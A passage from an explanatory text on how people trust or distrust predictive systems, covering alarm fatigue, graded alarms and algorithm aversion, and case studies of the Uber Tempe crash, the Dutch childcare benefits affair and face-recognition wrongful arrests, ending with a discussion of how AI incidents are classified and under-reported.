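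The results do not necessarily show distrust. Workers could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct values. A worker who judged every call from those records and the caller's account, without looking at the score, would also agree more often with the recalculated score than with the faulty one. This cannot explain all the workers' decisions, given the change after the launch. But for calls that should have had the mandatory label, the displayed score seems to have mattered little. Workers investigated about the same share of them whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

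De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was a key reason the workers succeeded. The workers had also learned to assess calls before the model existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The screen showed neither an explanation nor the inputs behind a score. Displaying them might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have discouraged workers from looking at the records.

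### The argument for encouraging distrust

Peters and Visser (2023) argue in a preprint, *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, that designers should encourage some distrust to help people avoid relying on wrong predictions. Developers often try to increase trust, for instance by adding explanations, and higher trust helps prevent disuse. But to prevent overtrust, people need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a prediction, and lowering trust does not give them that ability. Peters and Visser cite psychological research that found trust and distrust to be related but separate, so a person can have a good deal of both. They want designers to aim for enough trust combined with a "healthy" amount of distrust, by which they mean critical reflection.

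The quantity r is the share of right predictions that are accepted, and c is the share of wrong predictions that are rejected. No single level of trust can make both high, which supports part of this argument.

People who distrust a model seldom reject only its wrong predictions. If nine out of ten mandatory labels in Allegheny County were correct, the override rates would imply that workers overrode 43% of the wrong labels and about 33% of the right ones. Overrides would improve agreement with the recalculated label only if the first rate were more than nine times the second. This comparison is harsh on the workers, who were not supposed to follow every label and could have had other good reasons to close a call, such as a recent investigation of the same family. Still, it shows that even a well-informed group can be far from rejecting only the mistakes.

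Peters and Visser list ways to reduce excessive trust, including examples of a system's failures, its past performance and information about its limits. In experiments, general warnings have not reliably made people more careful, and the preprint presents no experiment of its own. The proposal is most defensible when it is narrow, like the training on a system's known weak spots described earlier. Telling nurses to be sceptical of the alarm in general would probably make them reject more correct alarms too.

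### Alarms that nobody answers

The inattentive team at the start of this section has learned from experience that 86% of alarms lead to nothing, but it has no particular opinion about the alarm itself. Researchers call it the *cry-wolf effect* when false alarms make people respond to later alarms less often or more slowly. Ahmed and colleagues add that redundant warnings have a similar effect and that desensitised clinicians respond less to critical warnings. If the nurses' response rate fell to 14%, the share of alarms that are correct, they would act on only about 22 of the 200 deteriorations.

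An alarm can be correct and still redundant. In most of the sepsis cases that the first Epic model caught at the University of Michigan, clinicians had already given timely antibiotics. A nurse who finds the patient already on treatment has as little reason to hurry to the next alarm as one who finds the patient well. An audit that counts only false alarms will underestimate how often staff find an alarm useless.

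False alarms and misses affect behaviour differently. Researchers who study alarms call acting when the alarm sounds *compliance*, and attending to other work while it is silent *reliance*, a narrower sense of the word than the one used so far. A nurse who has met many false alarms has reason to comply less, for example by responding more slowly. One who has seen patients deteriorate without an alarm has reason to rely on it less and make more rounds. The extra rounds take time but also protect patients, whereas slower responses only put them at risk.

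In practice the two habits are linked. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that a system prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses mainly reduced reliance, possibly because false alarms are more noticeable. The ward's nurses get false alarms every day, but a patient deteriorates without an alarm only about once every ten days.

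Recent sepsis models can produce more false alerts per correct one than the ward alarm. At Tufts, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, so only 4% of alerts were correct. If staff left 96% of such alerts unanswered, we couldn't tell from that figure alone whether they had ignored only false alerts or had missed nearly every patient with sepsis. A hospital that reports how often staff override or ignore alerts should also report how many of those alerts were correct.

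A hospital can also switch off alerts altogether, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. Staff then at least know that they have to watch for sepsis without help. But when individual nurses quietly stop responding to alerts, managers may believe that the alerts still protect patients.

### Fewer alarms, graded alarms and adjustable scores

The obvious remedy for ignored alarms is to have fewer of them. In the calibration table given earlier, 140 of the ward model's alarms have scores over 50%, and 70 of these are correct. Another 1,000 have scores between 5% and 50%, and 90 of these are correct. The hospital could sound the alarm only for scores over 50%, or it could use an urgent sound for those and a quiet note on the screen for the rest. The table below compares these designs under assumed response rates, counting each miss as 19 units of harm and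 each answered false alarm as one.

| Design and response | Alarms answered | Deteriorations acted on | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, half answered | 570 | 80 of 200 | 2,770 |
| Alarm only above 50%, all answered | 140 | 70 of 200 | 2,540 |
| Graded, all urgent and 30% of quiet alarms answered | 440 | 97 of 200 | 2,300 |
| One alarm, all answered | 1,140 | 160 of 200 | 1,740 |

Raising the threshold does less harm than an alarm that staff answer half the time. Nurses act on ten fewer deteriorations, but the 420 needless visits they avoid outweigh that loss. The graded alarm does better still. It has little downside as long as the quiet alarms do not distract nurses from the urgent ones, because if nurses ignored every quiet alarm, it would perform exactly like the higher threshold. Both designs depend on scores that rank patients well. If skew lowers sick patients' scores, their alarms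 will become quiet or disappear.

The last row shows that the original design is by far the best when there are enough staff to answer every alarm, so a hospital should not conclude too quickly that it has too many alarms. The hospital is choosing between more nurses and fewer alarms, and the threshold that is best in theory may not be best for the staff it has.

Without raising the threshold, the software could reduce alarms by suppressing them for patients who are already receiving the treatment an alarm would prompt, provided somebody is still monitoring whether the treatment works. Muting repeat alerts is riskier, as the simulation at Tufts showed.

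Researchers have proposed reducing distrust by giving operators some control over the output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this in three studies in which people could earn money for good forecasts, and reported that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people knowingly give up some accuracy in return for this control. That can still be worthwhile if they would otherwise reject the system completely. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors.

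If a nurse could change a risk score by at most three percentage points, she could silence an alarm for a patient at 6% but not for one at 80%. This limit would prevent her from dismissing the most urgent correct alarms, but also from correcting the near-100% score that a healthy patient gets from a Fahrenheit reading. She would therefore need a separate way to report faulty inputs.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other remedies, such as letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model, or presenting the system as one that takes individual characteristics into account. Presenting a system this way could increase reliance on a bad model as easily as on a good one. Letting operators adjust the output at least allows their own knowledge to affect the result, but only if they look at the output. A nurse who has stopped reading the scores will not adjust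 them, so a hospital with too many alarms has to reduce the number of alarms before this remedy can help.

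## Real cases in which several failures combined

Real accidents tend to involve several failures at once, whereas experiments usually isolate one. Some of these failures are of law or management, which the prediction classes do not cover. Official investigations and court records show this in a road death in Arizona, a benefits scandal in the Netherlands and a series of wrongful arrests in the United States.

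### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor records and video of the driver.

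The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object a type, then used the type and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an object of type "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Type assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Other events |
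|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The driver has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | The system plans to steer around her |
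| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The system detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounds; the driver has looked up about 0.8 seconds earlier |

All of these types were wrong, and switching between them caused a further problem. Each time the type changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving sideways. If it had kept one type, even a wrong one, it could have accumulated that evidence.

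The system's design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers reported meeting such pedestrians, and its training course prepared drivers for them. The omission is therefore better classified as a design failure than as skew, which is a mismatch between development and use.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because a false alarm could make it brake violently and unnecessarily. This delay resembled the slower response that ward nurses develop after too many false alarms. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to soften it.

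The delay probably made less difference than the late recognition. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system detected the emergency. The system could decelerate the car by at most 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 miles per hour.

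The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system took control of the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

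The safety driver received no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. The tablet beside her showed the car's route, and she had no indication that the system was withholding braking. But her job was to watch the road, and she had spent 34% of the drive looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

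The NTSB treats the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so it counts here as overtrust. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had often seen the car drive without her help. But drivers also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and one crash is not enough to determine how much the automation contributed to her distraction.

Many of the failures were in management. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom reviewed the video, even though its checks had caught 18 of them using phones in under a year. It also had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the drug-impaired pedestrian's choice of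 where to cross.

A watchful driver, a second crew member or Volvo's automatic braking might have prevented the pedestrian's death. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

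### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of families' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any excess. In 2013 its tax office began using a model to select applications for manual checks. The country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on the use of applicants' nationality.

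The model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance from home to the childcare centre. It gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. Each month, caseworkers checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director of the benefits office said that not having it raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to make the score high. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that.

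The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That makes the predictions biased, although the finding is about the use of nationality, not about different error rates between groups.

It is less clear whether the predictions were also skewed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a discriminatory loop in which a self-learning model reinforced its own bias against non-Dutch applicants. Such a loop is plausible if most of the new training examples came from applications the model had selected. But it should have made nationality look more predictive, and when the tax office retrained the model in 2018, nationality no longer helped to predict errors, so the office removed it from the model.

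The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although people often describe the affair as one in which an algorithm targeted dual nationals. Staff did keep data on second nationalities and used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In two investigations, staff, not a model, chose to request data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

A caseworker who received a flagged application could not see which indicators had raised its score, so they could not discover that nationality had contributed. The tax office could withhold payment in the meantime and ask for documents. It is hard to say whether caseworkers trusted the model too much, because they may often have found a real error. The model was designed to detect incorrect applications, and many mistakes were trivial.

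The worst harm came after that check, and a correct prediction could lead to it as easily as a wrong one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax office could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature, and that caseworkers could label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If those parents had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments.

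These rules harmed poor families most. The state covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low earners and 33.3% for high earners. If a signature was missing and childcare cost €12,000 a year, a poor family would have to repay €11,520 and a rich one about €4,000. A model that detected missing signatures perfectly, for every nationality, would have led to more ruinous repayment demands for the same number of checks.

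The model may not have selected most of the victims. Families had begun losing benefits years before it existed. At 100 applications a month, it would have flagged about 7,200 in six years, whereas 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward by mid-2021. This comparison is rough, because the tax office also said that in principle it checked every score above 0.8, which could mean more than 100 a month.

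An explanation of each score might have helped caseworkers notice the bias. Many parents could have corrected the error if the tax office had told them which document was missing, but it consistently refused to. A rule making repayment proportionate to the mistake would have prevented most of the financial harm, whatever the model predicted. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

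The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits affair and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the regulator's view that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that in 2025 the regulator raised serious doubts about the legality of other tax algorithms, and that the tax office considers those doubts exaggerated.

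### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Police face-recognition software compares a photograph with a stored collection and returns the faces that look most similar. Suppose the collection contains ten million people, including the culprit, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search then returns about eleven people, the culprit and ten innocent people, so before any further checks each match has only about a 9% chance of being right. If a detective then checks who could have been in town that day, and only 1% of innocent people pass, anyone who remains has about a 91% chance of being the culprit.

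In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, roughly 1,200 miles away. She spent almost six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and one of its detectives, as Biometric Update reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She alleges that the detective sought a warrant based on a match from Clearview AI's facial recognition software, even though she had never been to North Dakota, she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video, and no witness had identified her.

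The police allegedly searched with the photograph on a fake identity card instead of the surveillance footage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. If so, even a correct match would only have identified the person pictured on the card, who might not be the thief. In March 2026, the city acknowledged investigative errors. The police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

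Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If that account is right, West Fargo police had no better technology than the other department but still did not act on the wrong prediction.

Other suits that moved forward in 2026 concern earlier arrests, including that of Robert Dillon of Florida. He appeared in a list of possible matches to grainy footage of a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his claim that an officer treated the list as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was allegedly a regular customer.

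In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer telephoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to settle who Killinger was. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice in the state's motor vehicles department. According to the complaint, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

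In each of these cases, a wrong prediction was followed by what looks like overtrust. The Reno officer is the clearest example, because he had contrary evidence in his hand and invented a conspiracy to explain it away. Tests of some software have found large differences in error rates between groups, but a single arrest is not enough to show that bias caused it. Other failures had nothing to do with the software. Lipps, for example, says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail and that nobody interviewed her.

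Written rules did not prevent these arrests. The complaint in the Lipps case cites policies in West Fargo and the state of North Dakota that already forbid officers to rely on a match alone. The Reno police had no policy on the technology. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy treated matches only as leads, but a detective allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio later showed he had not been at the bank.

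A federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective automatic immunity at this stage. The decision is preliminary and comes from one court, but the prospect of personal liability may influence detectives more than another written policy would.

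### How annotators classify incidents

The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm involving AI so that others can avoid repeating it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes its two main taxonomies. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, classifies the harm, such as the death in the Tempe crash. The other, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed.

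By 2024, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 incidents and GMF to 188. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the whole database. It also notes that it is unclear whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The Dutch affair could count as one incident or as tens of thousands, while each wrongful arrest would probably count separately. Totals for different kinds of failure are therefore hard to compare.

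Causes are harder to classify than harms because press reports contain few technical details. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes the GMF procedure. An annotator identifies the system's goal, retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses their labels and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods and causes. This is sensible when information is scarce, but if the first few incidents with a certain goal are labelled with the wrong cause, that cause will look likely for the next one.

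An operator's account can also mislead an annotator. In July 2017 the Dutch tax office told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office said that this and a related statement had been incorrect or incomplete. Anyone who classified the affair from the 2017 statement would have had reason to leave out bias.

CSET put its classifications through several stages of review and audit to keep annotators consistent, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Studies of two other schemes measured agreement directly. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers who had developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents each tagged the same five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags that two coders share divided by the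 number that either of them used:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder tags the Tempe crash "wrong" and "overtrust", and another tags it "wrong", "skewed" and "overtrust", their agreement index is 0.67, because they share two of the three tags. The researchers' average was 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, partly because two of them knew much less about that subject than the third. When ChatGPT did the tagging, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. The sample was only five incidents, and coders who had not helped design the scheme might agree less.

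*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports much closer agreement among engineers who classified 156 breakdowns of services that run AI models. They chose among four root causes, such as infrastructure failure, and followed a written rulebook. A second round of labels for 31 of the incidents matched the first in about 90% of cases. The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

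κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if coders agree on 90% of incidents and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83. The engineers' kappa was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

The two studies use different measures, so 0.89 and 0.71 are not directly comparable. The engineers also had a much easier task, because they picked one of four technical causes using explicit rules, while the security researchers could apply any number of open-ended tags.

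Nobody has tested the four classes and three responses in this way, but the cases suggest where coders would disagree. In the Lipps case, somebody deliberately made a fake identity card, and the police allegedly used its photograph as the model's input. A coder who reads the definition of corruption literally might apply it here, while another would object that the thief meant to deceive a bank, not the software. In the Tempe case, coders might disagree about whether a situation that the designers knew about but left out counts as skew. A rulebook could settle both points, though coders could then agree even if its rules were badly chosen.

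### Failures that leave no record

Even perfectly consistent coders can classify only the incidents reported to them, and some failures are much more likely to be reported than others. When someone trusts a prediction too much and the result is a crash or a wrongful arrest, there is a victim, a plainly wrong prediction and often a lawsuit. When a nurse ignores a correct alarm, the record shows that the patient got worse, but the software worked, so nobody has an obvious reason to report an AI failure.

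Suppose that overtrust causes 100 harmful events in a year and ignored correct alarms cause 300. If one in five overtrust events reaches a database but only one in a hundred ignored-alarm events does, the database will contain 20 cases of overtrust and three of ignored alarms. Overtrust will look almost seven times as common as ignored alarms, although it is a third as common. These figures are invented, but real databases are likely to be skewed in the same direction.

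West Fargo's decision not to act on the match became public because Fargo did act on it. If both departments had declined to act, Lipps would probably never have known about the match. If the match had been correct and both had dismissed it, the theft would have gone unsolved.

Overtrust often goes unrecorded. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The Reno suit alleges that officers there have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on such matches. The two numbers measure different things. An officer who arrests someone on an uncorroborated match makes the same mistake as the one who arrested Killinger, but if the officer has the right person, the case will not appear in a count of wrongful arrests. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union also says that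 police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. In those cases, even the victim may not learn that software was involved.

Incident databases can therefore show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens compared with others. To compare frequencies, an organisation has to record predictions, responses and outcomes even when no one is harmed. Uber's test cars already collected some of this information. Whenever a safety driver took over, the tablet showed two icons for marking the situation as potentially hazardous or harmless. These entries recorded errors that a person had caught in time, which public databases seldom include.
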